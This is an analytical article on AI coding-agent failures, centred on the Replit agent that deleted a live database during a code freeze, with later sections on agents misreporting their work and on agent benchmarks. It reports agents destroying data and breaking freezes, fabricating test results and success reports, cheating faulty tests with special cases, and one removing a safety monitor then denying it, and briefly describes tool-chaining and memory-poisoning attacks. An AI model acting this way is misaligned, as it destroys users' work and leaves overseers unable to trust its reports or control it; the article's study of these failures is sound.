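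Lemkin at first thought he wouldn't get his data back. The agent had told him that a rollback could not restore a database and that it had destroyed every version. On 19 July, about two days after the deletion, he posted that he had tried the rollback and it had worked. Masad confirmed that Replit kept backups and could restore a whole project with one click. According to Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, Replit saves the code and the data together at each checkpoint, and a rollback replaces the current database with the saved one.

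Several publications reported the deletion as permanent, although the data was recovered. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* said that Replit had no rollback features and "Everything was lost." CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project* called the deletion irrevocable. Analytics India Magazine wrote that there was no way to reverse it, then listed one-click restore among Replit's improvements. The mistake likely came from the agent's false claim that the deletion could not be reversed, which Lemkin had believed and repeated in his early posts. By his account, the agent had also been inventing data and test reports that week.

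Lemkin went back to work on 19 July. The next day he complained on X that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. Seconds after that post, he wrote, the agent broke another freeze.

### One database and a freeze in words only

Replit said in the announcement of its fix, quoted by PulseAugur, that its apps had until then used "a single database for both development and live customer data". An agent doing ordinary development work therefore had permission to change production data, and any experiment with the database's structure was run on live records.

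Lemkin had not known this. SaaStr accepted some blame in its own account, saying its team had never imagined that the preview and development databases would be the same one. The information was available on Replit's user forum, where someone replied to a customer in the thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?* that Replit did not directly support separate databases. Some customers had got around this by connecting a second database from an outside supplier. But Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted its product to people with no coding skills, who were unlikely to know that they should ask.

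The freeze was also only text in the agent's prompt, because Replit gave Lemkin no way to make the system refuse changes. SaaStr says he repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but The Register's article seems to connect the eleven warnings with a different offence, the creation of 4,000 fictional people. The database would have accepted the command however many warnings he gave.

### What Replit changed

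Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", offered Lemkin a refund and announced several changes. The first, the separation of databases, arrived the next day, a Monday, as a test version that would take some weeks to reach every app, according to HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode*.

| Change | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Development commands that act directly on live records | Harmful changes that the user publishes |
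| Better backups and one-click restore | Permanent loss of anything saved at a checkpoint | The deletion itself, and the loss of later work |
| Compulsory search of Replit's documentation | Some false advice about recovery | The deletion itself |
| A planning mode in which the agent can only chat | Changes while the user is still discussing an idea | Changes after the user returns to building |
| Staging environments, for trying out a release | Some faulty releases | Faults that nobody notices in the trial |

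Only the separate databases would have kept the agent's command away from the live records. They work whether or not the model follows instructions, because a command sent to the development database cannot empty the production one. However, Replit's 2026 documentation says that when a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database also apply to production, including deleted columns and tables. An agent that deletes a table in development could therefore still delete it from the live app, but only after a person publishes the app, perhaps without knowing that the table is missing.

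The rollback feature already existed, and the main problem was that the agent gave wrong information about it. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. The new document search should help with questions that those documents answer, although a model can still misread them.

SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. The mode does stop changes while the user stays in it. Lemkin seems to have wanted finished parts of the app to stay unchanged while the agent worked on the rest, which is harder and would require permissions for individual files and tables.

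### The Gemini CLI file loss

A few days after the Replit deletion, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new one. By his account, in the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent did not detect the failure and moved the files to the nonexistent folder. Gupta believed that Windows then gave each file the same name, so that each overwrote the one before.

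The last part may be wrong. Gupta wrote the analysis with an AI model's help and said he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool worked. Programmers in a discussion reproduced on frontpage pointed out that Windows normally refuses to move several files onto a single name, and that no leftover file appeared in the folder afterwards. They did not determine where the files went. Whatever the cause, the agent continued without checking that each step had worked.

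Separate databases or a stricter freeze would not have helped Gupta. He had told the agent to move those files, so it needed permission to change them, and the loss happened inside the folder he had given it. A copy of the folder would have protected him from the loss. He was using a folder he had set up for experiments, so he lost much less than Lemkin might have.

### Who or what was to blame

Lemkin asked on X "how could anyone on planet earth use it in production" if Replit ignored all orders and deleted the database. A fair answer in July 2025 was that nobody should, because the product could not protect live data from its own agent. Replit's first fix addressed that problem, so his question had less force within weeks.

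His later comments were more measured. He told Fortune that Replit's changes were good steps and that vibe-coded apps would eventually be fit for many commercial uses, but weren't yet. He said that in future he would challenge an agent that told him data was gone. He also came close to arguing for least privilege when he warned, according to heise, that users must be completely sure which data an agent can touch, because it will touch that data in ways they can't predict.

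The Stack put more of the blame on Lemkin. It said he had accepted the agent's claim that a rollback would not restore the database, although Replit's quick-start guide said rollbacks included database changes. It also said that he had not published his full prompts and that he was using the word "production" for what looked like a pet project. The point about the guide is fair, but reading it would not have prevented the deletion, only the two days in which he thought the data was gone. A more experienced developer might have asked about the database before putting real records in it, and would probably have stopped relying on written instructions to freeze the code after the agent ignored the first few.

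Some users do take the blame for an agent's mistakes. After a later accident with Claude Code, a developer named Grigorev told Fortune (2026) that he hoped people would learn from his mistakes and build in the safeguards he had left out. Claude Code's permission rules gave him an option that Lemkin didn't have.

Analysts quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* were similarly divided. Andrew Cornwall of Forrester Research said that software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone, and that companies could enforce the controls professional developers already know. Torsten Volk of Enterprise Strategy Group attributed the problem to the model, which he said predicts what "sounds right" without accounting for the bigger picture.

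Gary Marcus made the fullest version of Volk's argument in August 2025, in his essay on agents as a dud. He wrote that mimicry drives language models, which produce the kinds of words people use when they carry out a task, without the "deep understanding" that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had called for in 2019. He concluded that agents have "no concept of what it means to delete a database" and that whether they blunder depends mainly on what they happen to imitate.

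Besides the Replit deletion, Marcus cited a test by the company Penrose in which models kept a year's worth of accounts and their errors built up over time. He also cited a large security study in which 1.45% of attacks succeeded against even the best-defended agent, and he blamed this weakness on a superficial understanding of requests. He proposed combining language models with explicit reasoning and a model of the world. Both results show that the agents of the time were unreliable, but they are weaker evidence of why, since a system can lose track of a long set of accounts and still understand what a balance is.

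In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a general forecast that agents that worked properly were about a decade away. He thought they still lacked several abilities, including a lasting memory of what users tell them, which could explain why an agent would keep breaking the same freeze. A decade already looks too long for much software work, given how fast METR's time horizons have grown. But Lemkin complained that the agent would not stop, and those horizons don't measure that.

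### Was it a lack of understanding?

Marcus infers from the blunder that the agent lacked a concept, but an agent that fully understood deletion could have made the same mistake because of poor permissions alone. While working in development, it might see a database that appears empty, take it for a faulty test copy, and run the usual command to rebuild the tables. That would be a sensible repair on a disposable copy, but if development and production shared one database, the command would delete the live records.

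A human developer new to Replit could have caused the same loss, since Lemkin himself did not know that there was only one database. So the deletion alone doesn't show whether the agent failed to understand what it was doing or lacked information about which environment it was in.

Bad permissions explain why the command reached the live records, and they were probably the main reason the mistake was serious, but they don't explain why the agent issued the command during a freeze. A competent developer under orders to change nothing would have stopped and asked, even on a test copy. The agent broke a freeze again on 20 July, after the data was restored, which suggests that the problem went beyond one confusing moment.

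This still doesn't establish Marcus's conclusion. Breaking a rule doesn't show a failure to understand it, since drivers who run a red light usually know what it means. The agent may have given more weight to repairing the database than to the freeze, or wrongly believed that the command was harmless. It may also have lost the instruction partway through a long session. It quoted the rule from replit.md in its apology, but that shows only that the rule was in the prompt by then. Without Lemkin's full prompts, an outsider can't tell which of these happened.

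Marcus's account also fits almost any result, because if mimicry works only some of the time, both a deleted database and a year without accidents are consistent with it. It needs a prediction about when agents will fail. One test would be to replay the same situation many times, telling the agent in half the runs that the database is a disposable copy and in the other half that it holds the only copy of customers' records, with everything else unchanged. An agent that grasps what deletion means should be far more careful in the second case. If it were equally careless in both, Marcus would have much better evidence than Lemkin's posts.

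The experiment by Qu and colleagues comes fairly close to this. Claude Code clearly responded when the prompt spelled out the user's consent, but it may only have been matching its actions to the wording. That explanation is closer to Marcus's view than to the idea that Claude Code had worked out what the user would mind losing.

Some deletions don't show whether the agent understood what deleting means. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a 2026 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that an agent's command to remove a folder had destroyed work and personal files. A reply explained that when one Windows command-line program passes such a command to another, misplaced quotation marks can shorten the folder's address so that it points to the whole drive. The command also bypasses the Recycle Bin. An agent could know what deletion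 means, choose the right folder and still erase the disk. A sandbox that confined the agent to the project folder would have protected the personal files.

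## From July 2025: agents that misreport what they did

Users who delegate work to an agent depend on its report, because few of them follow every tool call. An agent that resumes a job in a new session may also have only the written record of earlier sessions. If an agent breaks something but reports success, the user carries on as though the work were sound, when an accurate report would usually have let them arrange a repair. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, with hindsight, he wouldn't have relied on the Replit agent's word that his data was gone.

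Suppose an agent fails at 10 of every 100 tasks. If it reports honestly, the user receives 90 reports of success and 10 of failure, and knows which tasks need attention. If it reports half of its failures as successes, the user receives 95 reports of success, of which five, or 5.3%, are false. The user would have to check all 95 to find those five. In general, if an agent fails at a share *f* of its tasks and reports a share *m* of the failures as successes, the share of reported successes that are false is *fm*/(1 − *f* + *fm*).

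| Tasks that fail | Failures reported as successes | Reported successes that are false | Checks needed per false report found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 10% | 10 |
| 10% | Half | 5.3% | 19 |
| 10% | One in ten | 1.1% | 91 |
| 2% | Half | 1.0% | 99 |

In the last two rows, an agent that admits more of its failures does about as well by this measure as one that fails less often. Either improvement also makes the remaining false reports harder to find.

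False reports also compound. If a job has ten parts, each reported as done, and 5.3% of such reports are false, the chance that all ten parts are actually done is 58%. In the other 42% of cases, the agent can't repair what it missed, because its record lists every part as done.

### The false statements in the Replit case

In the accounts that give dates, the Replit agent fabricated reports and data before it deleted the database. Gil writes in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day of the project, about 13 July, the agent had generated fake reports and invented people. TechTarget reports that on 17 July Lemkin complained that it had been covering up bugs with fake data all day and, worst of all, "lying about our unit test". (A unit test is an automatic check of one small piece of a program.) His posts about the deletion came later. Many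 retellings combine the agent's false statements into a single cover-up. SFist (2025), for example, reported that the agent deleted the database and then tried to hide this by fabricating reports and user data.

The agent made two false or misleading statements about the deletion, though the invented data wasn't a cover for it. According to Hackaday, the agent first reported that the database "appears empty" and that "something happened" to clear it since Lemkin last logged in. This left out the agent's own command. Lemkin later complained on SaaStr, his company's site, that agents hide what they have done and use the passive voice. The omission may not have been deliberate, since an agent in a new session may not have the earlier command in its prompt.

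When questioned, the agent admitted running the command, but then falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible. This was its most dangerous false statement. If Lemkin had acted on it and rebuilt the app from scratch, he would have thrown away recoverable data. The claim also made the agent's mistake look worse than it was, which makes a deliberate cover-up seem less likely.

### Confessions

Lemkin pressed the agent to explain itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when asked to score it.

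A similar text became famous in April 2026, after an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why and published its answer as a "written confession" in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying", had run a destructive action without being asked and had not understood what it was doing. Live Science used the answer's opening words as a headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

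This answer is good evidence of what the agent did, but not of why. The agent's prompt showed that it had run a destructive command nobody had asked for, and anyone with the log could confirm this. "Guessed" is a claim about why it ran the command. A model can't reliably tell why it wrote something earlier, so it produces a plausible explanation. When a customer demands to know why his data is gone, the most plausible reply is an apology for carelessness.

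If the real cause had been a misleading label in the cloud provider's system, the agent would probably still have apologised for not verifying. A confession that is about as likely under either cause shouldn't change anyone's view of which cause was the real one.

*Why You Can't Trust a Chatbot to Talk About Itself* makes this argument about the Replit agent and about Grok, a chatbot that gave users several conflicting explanations of its own suspension. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised readers to treat the details with skepticism, because some came from the chatbot. A commenter on a FreeBSD forum went further and compared the agent's confession to one from a tarot deck. That is a little unfair, because an agent can read logs, and its confession can at least help an investigator decide which commands to look up.

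Demanding a confession may also make the agent worse. Lemkin even asked for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support staff, according to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*. Goedecke thinks that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea. Sinha and colleagues offer some support for this view. They found that earlier errors can lead some models to make new ones, and a long apology fills the prompt with errors.

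### How often agents misreport

In April 2025, before Lemkin's project, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. In one conversation it insisted that it had used a laptop. METR found that o3 tried to game its tests in about 1–2% of cases, according to The Decoder.

Better evidence about ordinary work came in November 2026. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared each of 435 reports, taken from real sessions between developers and coding agents, with the record of what the agent had done up to that point. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support.

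The 37% figure counts every report with at least one overconfident claim, even if the report made a dozen claims, so it isn't the share of tasks that failed. It also includes claims that went further than the agent's evidence but happened to be right. Still, a developer who takes every sentence of such reports as established will often be mistaken.

Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, a developer reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", but it had not established that the code worked. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code skipped any instruction that began with a comment, and every instruction did.

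Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time. The 12.7 minutes exclude the time the user spent reading and typing, and neither average includes false claims that no user noticed.

Agents overstate their success far more often than they understate it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Users can therefore usually believe an agent that admits failure and check only reports of success. The Replit agent's claim about the rollback was an exception.

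Agents less often take an obvious shortcut and then report the job as done. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small projects, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs per set-up, most never claimed success after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Twelve runs are too few to show that the behaviour is negligible, since an agent that did this 20% of the time would have about a 7% chance of never doing it in 12 runs.

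The counts also depend on what the researcher treats as misreporting. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) confirmed 13 overclaims by four coding agents. In one, Codex first said that two functions were implemented, then said that its own tests had failed because a package was missing. Some users would consider that message honest despite its first sentence, because it disclosed the failure.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave agents tasks with tests that no correct program could pass, so any agent that passed them had cheated. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in five of 180 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in two of 120. Each time an agent cheated, it wrote a special case into the program to produce the answer needed to pass the faulty test.

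Ghosh collected 55 cheats, including some from further runs in which a notice warned of a review. Sonnet and Opus produced 52 of them and mentioned the special case in none of those, mostly because they wrote no message to the user. Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the agent had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports named the special case. These reports were probably far more reliable than an explanation demanded after a disaster, because the question was neutral and the answer was in the text the agent had just produced.

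### Fabrication, rewards and concealment

It is hard to tell from a false report why the model made it. Halstead and Westover note that when a model claims to have done something beyond its abilities, it may have made the claim up, told the user what they wanted to hear, or deliberately deceived them.

Fabrication explains the claim about the rollback well. Replit said that the agent lacked the relevant documents, and the agent filled the gap with a false statement that didn't benefit it. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or inventions, but the agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone. This suggests fabrication rather than deliberate deception, since a competent deceiver would have wanted the emails to arrive.

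But fabrication doesn't fully explain why the errors lean towards success. Part of the reason may be that models learn from people's work reports, which usually announce success. Training could strengthen the habit. Companies train agents partly by scoring their work, sometimes with another model as the judge, and if the judge gives credit for confident closing statements, agents will learn to write them. Yang and colleagues cite a model, trained to simulate the results of an agent's actions, that learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores rose although its predictions were no more accurate. But they also cite a test in which persuasive answers with no relevant content won less than 1% of comparisons.

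Lemkin had a rougher version of this idea. He called Claude, the model behind Replit's agent, a "heat-seeking missile to make you happy", and wrote on SaaStr that it tries on the first request, starts cheating on the second and makes things up on the third. The general idea is plausible, but the only evidence he gave for the three stages was his own experience.

To count as concealment, a false statement must be one that the model had worked out was false and made anyway. The strongest evidence comes from the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini difficult requests, such as carrying out a program's steps exactly, and reported that its reasoning often revealed an intention to deceive. They suggested that OpenAI's training method might predictably lead to this, in which case the rewards used in training would help explain the concealment.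 According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed a safety monitor and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. The company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but could not yet explain it satisfactorily.

Ghosh's results count against concealment as the usual explanation, because an agent trying to hide a cheat would be unlikely to describe it as soon as somebody asked. Adding a plain rule against special cases to Sonnet's instructions cut its cheats from 22 to one on the same 60 tasks, while adding "This session is recorded" cut them to six. The drop to six could mean that Sonnet was trying to avoid being caught, but the larger drop from the rule suggests that a clear instruction mattered more.

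Everyday overstatement probably happens mostly because models readily make things up and training rewards the appearance of success. Concealment looks much rarer, but it matters more when a company decides which permissions to give an agent, because asking for a fuller report won't help if the agent is hiding something.

If training contributes to the problem, different training might reduce it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. The models admit this most of the time, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*. That would be a great improvement on not reporting at all, but the table above shows how much depends on the cases they don't admit.

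### Checking the work instead of the report

Defenders of agents can reply that nobody has to rely on an agent's own account of its work. The harness runs every tool call, so ordinary software can log them all, and a company can run its own tests on the finished work. Ghosh did both, using a program outside the agent's reach to keep a signed record of every call and running hidden tests on a copy of the work that the agent could not alter. Lemkin also had an independent check, because he could try the rollback himself.

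This is a good reply for much software work, but a record of actions still has to be interpreted. Ghosh wrote fixed rules for spotting cheats in the record, and they caught 27 of the 55. Another model, reading only the agents' final reports, caught all 55, because the agents had described what they did. In a trial with a much smaller model, a label based only on the record marked nine runs as false claims of success, although in each one the agent had said it edited the contradictory test. The best check used both the record and the report.

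Someone also has to check the agent's log, which can contain more than a thousand tool calls from a single day. A person who reviewed them all would lose much of the time the agent had saved, but a second model can do it instead. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that uses their list of common kinds of false claim to check each claim in a report against the log. On 419 reports it scored 93% on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, about 13 points better than the same model given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The researchers labelled the reports themselves, so the detector may do less well by another team's standards. It is already good enough to point a developer to doubtful sentences in a report, but not to approve a change to a production database on its own.

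A check can also test the wrong version of an agent's work. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Anyone who searched the log for a successful run might have accepted the report, so the test has to run on the final version, after the agent has finished.

Many tasks have no such test. A log can show that an agent opened 200 emails, but not whether its summary left out the one that mattered. The user has to repeat some of the work to check it, and a small sample can easily miss rare failures. If five of 95 reported successes are false, a user who checks ten at random is more likely than not to miss all five.

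## 2025 and 2026: the studies sceptics cite, and where the scores stand now

The Replit deletion shows how badly one agent went wrong, but not how often agents do their work properly. For that, sceptics cite benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many of the numbers they quote come from four studies published in late 2024 and 2025. In May 2026 Marcus added a claim about 847 agents already in service. The four studies are mostly sound, but the models they tested are now more than a year old, and a low score often means only that the agent didn't finish the job.

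### Office work in simulated companies

The claim that agents fail 70% of the time comes from *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents in a simulated software start-up. The start-up has internal websites for chat, file sharing, project planning and code, and a language model plays the staff. An agent gets a browser, a code editor and a command line, and may have to message a colleague for information missing from its instructions. The 175 tasks cover software development, project management, human resources, finance and similar work. Agents earn points for reaching checkpoints in each task, and in most cases a short program checks whether they have reached them.

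The best of the twelve models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. A completed task scores 100%, and any other task scores half the percentage of its points that the model earned. Gemini therefore earned an average of only about 26% of the points on the tasks it failed, so near misses can't have been common.

Futurism called the failure rate "absolutely painful" in July 2025. Marcus cited its article in his essay calling agents a dud, where he described failure rates of 70% "on some tasks". That was the best agent's failure rate across all the tasks, and the other agents did worse. But no people took the test, so nobody knows what share of the tasks an ordinary employee would have completed.

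Many of the failures that Xu and colleagues describe would have harmed nobody, but the completion rate doesn't distinguish these from more serious ones. One agent couldn't close a welcome message on the file-sharing site. Another asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, got a name, and stopped as though the task were finished. More worryingly, an agent that couldn't find the right person on the chat system renamed another user to match. In a real company, that would falsify a staff account and might send private messages to the wrong person.

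In May 2025 Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records, published a similar test, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). *CRMArena-Pro* used two copies of that software filled with invented records, one for a company selling to consumers and one for a company selling to other businesses. Nine models attempted 19 kinds of task, such as sending a complaint to the right team or spotting an invalid product combination in a price quote. The best success rate was about 58% when the request contained everything the agent needed, and about 35% when a simulated user gave the details bit by bit. Salesforce also sells agents for this kind of work, so it had little reason to make them look bad.

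Both percentages are Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but they come from different companies. Its score fell from 58.3% to 30.0% at the consumer company and from 54.1% to 35.1% at the other. Quoting 58% and 35% together implies a drop of 23 points, when the actual drops were 28 and 19. Huang and colleagues read 20 of the failed conversations and found that in nine the agent hadn't asked for all the information it needed. An agent that acts on incomplete information could do harm in a real system, but these agents could only search the records, not change them.

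Huang and colleagues also asked the agents for information a customer shouldn't see, such as another customer's phone number or the company's internal sales figures. No model refused more than 2.9% of these requests. Adding a confidentiality rule to the instructions raised Gemini's refusals from 0.4% to 24.2%, but its success on ordinary customer questions fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

For the argument about permissions, this result matters more than the 58%, because an unanswered question is usually harmless, unlike a leak. Least privilege can also largely prevent such leaks. If the software limits an agent to the records of the customer it is talking to, the agent can't reveal anyone else's phone number, however poor its judgement.

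### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard, because most of its 240 projects are work that freelancers had sold to clients. The projects include product designs, animated videos, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

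In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Beyond the Hype*, an article from the United Nations University, reported that agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks", which was a fair summary at the time but was out of date by July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The difference hardly matters, because with 240 projects the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 21%.

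The increase is too large to be chance, but better models may not explain all of it, because the center had also improved the agents' software. Each model now ran in its maker's own coding agent, could operate more than 30 professional programs, and had up to 24 hours per project. A critic agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, not far below the median freelancer's price. Stronger models have come out since July, so the best agents may well do better now.

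Even an agent that scores 15.8% falls short on about five projects in six. That is good evidence against replacing a freelance designer with an agent, but weak evidence that the agent is dangerous. For example, Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that looked good at first sight but had crude prongs holding the stone. A client who rejected the design would lose some time and money but could still hire a jeweller.

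A client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen model and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a picture of the model. This failure is more troubling because, as with the false reports of success that coding agents write, a client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work.

The center also tried to calculate time horizons like METR's, but they didn't fit because agents succeeded about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. Agents still can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. An employer therefore can't assume that an agent with a long time horizon in software can do a short job of another kind.

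### Agents that carry out bad requests

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, October 2025), a study of computer-use agents, bears more directly on permissions. The researchers looked for what they called blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a request whether or not it is safe, sensible or possible. They compared the agents to Mr. Magoo, a near-sighted cartoon character who wanders through danger without noticing.

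They wrote 90 tasks of three kinds, 30 of each:

- **The context makes a harmless request harmful.** The user asks the agent to post the contents of a text file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat.
- **The request is ambiguous.** The user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents that chose by name often ran one that deleted all the files.
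- **The request contradicts itself or can't be done.** The user wants to protect confidential files with a setting that opens them to everybody.

Another language model read the record of each attempt and judged whether the agent intended to go ahead and whether it fully did so. On average across nine models, agents showed that intention in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. The language model's judgments matched those of human reviewers about 94% of the time on a sample of 48 attempts.

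The press coverage went further, as in 404 Media's *Nvidia and Microsoft Researchers Say AI Agents Don't Care About Safety or Reliability*. But only one of the nine researchers worked at Nvidia, and she had done some of the work while at Microsoft. More importantly, neither percentage describes everyday use, because Shayegani and colleagues had revised the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably brought out the fault.

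How often an agent would go wrong in practice depends on how common such requests are. If one request in 100 contained a trap of this kind, an agent that fell for 41% of them would go wrong on about 0.4% of requests. Someone who made 50 requests a day would see this about every five days. If only one request in 10,000 contained a trap, they would see it about every 16 months.

The consequences also varied a lot. In one impossible task, the user asked agents to set aside 20,000 gigabytes of disk space. Some agents kept trying with ever more powerful commands and damaged the test computer so badly that it wouldn't start. In another impossible task, agents kept scrolling through YouTube for a video uploaded 46 years earlier, which wasted time but did no damage.

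The comparison between models supports one of the critics' stronger arguments, that greater ability makes an agent more dangerous if its judgement doesn't improve as well. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, intended to go ahead in 88.8% of tasks but managed it in only 17.7%, because it often lacked the skill. GPT-5 intended to go ahead in 85.5% and managed it in 45.5%. Judgement did differ between models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 intended to go ahead least often, in 63.3% of tasks. Instructions to consider the context or to pause before acting reduced the risk, but it remained substantial.

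All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current agents. But Qu and colleagues still found the problem in their 2026 folder-tidying test.

### The claim about 847 deployments

In *Autonomous Agents are a Shitshow* (May 2026), Marcus publicised a study of 847 agent deployments in healthcare, finance, customer service and code generation. He credited it to researchers from Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Nvidia and two other institutions. By his account, 91% of the deployments were vulnerable to tool-chaining attacks, in which each action is allowed on its own but the combination is not. For example, an agent might be allowed to read customer files and to send email, and an attacker could get it to email the files. He also wrote that 89.4% of agents drifted from their goals after about 30 steps, and that 94% of agents with added memory were vulnerable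 to attackers planting false information in it.

Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, describes the 94% differently, as the share of attacks on an agent's memory that succeeded in a controlled test of four types of agent. On that account, the figure does not measure the share of hospitals or banks with a vulnerable agent. Both accounts are second-hand, so the 94% is not reliable evidence about agents in service unless the original paper confirms that reading.

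Even if Marcus reported the 91% correctly, it is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the researchers attacked each deployment. If each attack had an independent 5% chance of success, 47 attempts on each deployment would break into 91% of the deployments at least once. If the researchers made only one attempt on each, 91% would mean that the agents had almost no defences. A reader would also need to know how the researchers chose the 847 deployments and whether they attacked live systems, copies or written descriptions, since few hospitals would let outsiders attack an agent that has access to patients' records.

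The drift figure has a similar problem, since an agent that opens one irrelevant file has drifted in some sense. None of the percentages measures actual break-ins or losses. Marcus was right that agents with broad access are hard to secure, but the prompt injection tests are better evidence of this. The percentages are too uncertain to show how common or serious the problem is.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

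Critics often keep quoting a score after better models have replaced the ones tested. Anthropic's first computer-use model scored 14.9% on the computer-use test OSWorld in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, but hardly anyone would now be interested in an agent with the 2024 model's abilities.

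The software around the model also affects the score. Using GPT-4o, Xu and colleagues got a success rate of 8.6% with one harness and 4.0% with another that divided the work among several agents. Huang and colleagues used a simple method in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) adapts the imaginary start-up to give agents a large set of purpose-built tools, so an agent can fetch a file directly without having to close a welcome message first. Shayegani and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps, which may have hidden some ability and prevented some damage.

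Sceptics also tend to treat a failed task as a dangerous one, although the four headline figures count very different things.

| Study | Figure sceptics can quote | What it counts | Harm it could do in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 70% | Tasks the best agent didn't complete | Usually none, but one agent renamed a user |
| CRMArena-Pro | 65% | Tasks the best agent failed when details came bit by bit | Wrong answers, and leaks in a separate test |
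| Remote Labor Index | 97.5%, now 84% | Projects where the best agent's work fell short of a professional's | Little, if the client checks the work |
| *Just Do It!?* | 81% | Trap tasks where agents intended to go ahead | Serious in some cases, for the 41% carried out |

Benchmarks can also make agents look better than they would be in a job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They concluded that even a high score would not mean an agent could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They did expect agents with higher scores to be more useful.

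Employees rarely get a complete brief with every file they need. Xu and colleagues mostly chose tasks with clear goals, partly because a program had to be able to check the results. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to people, and work whose results the client has to wait for, such as improving a website's search ranking. These omissions probably helped the agents, although leaving out back-end programming, which is work on the parts of an application that users don't see, probably hurt them.

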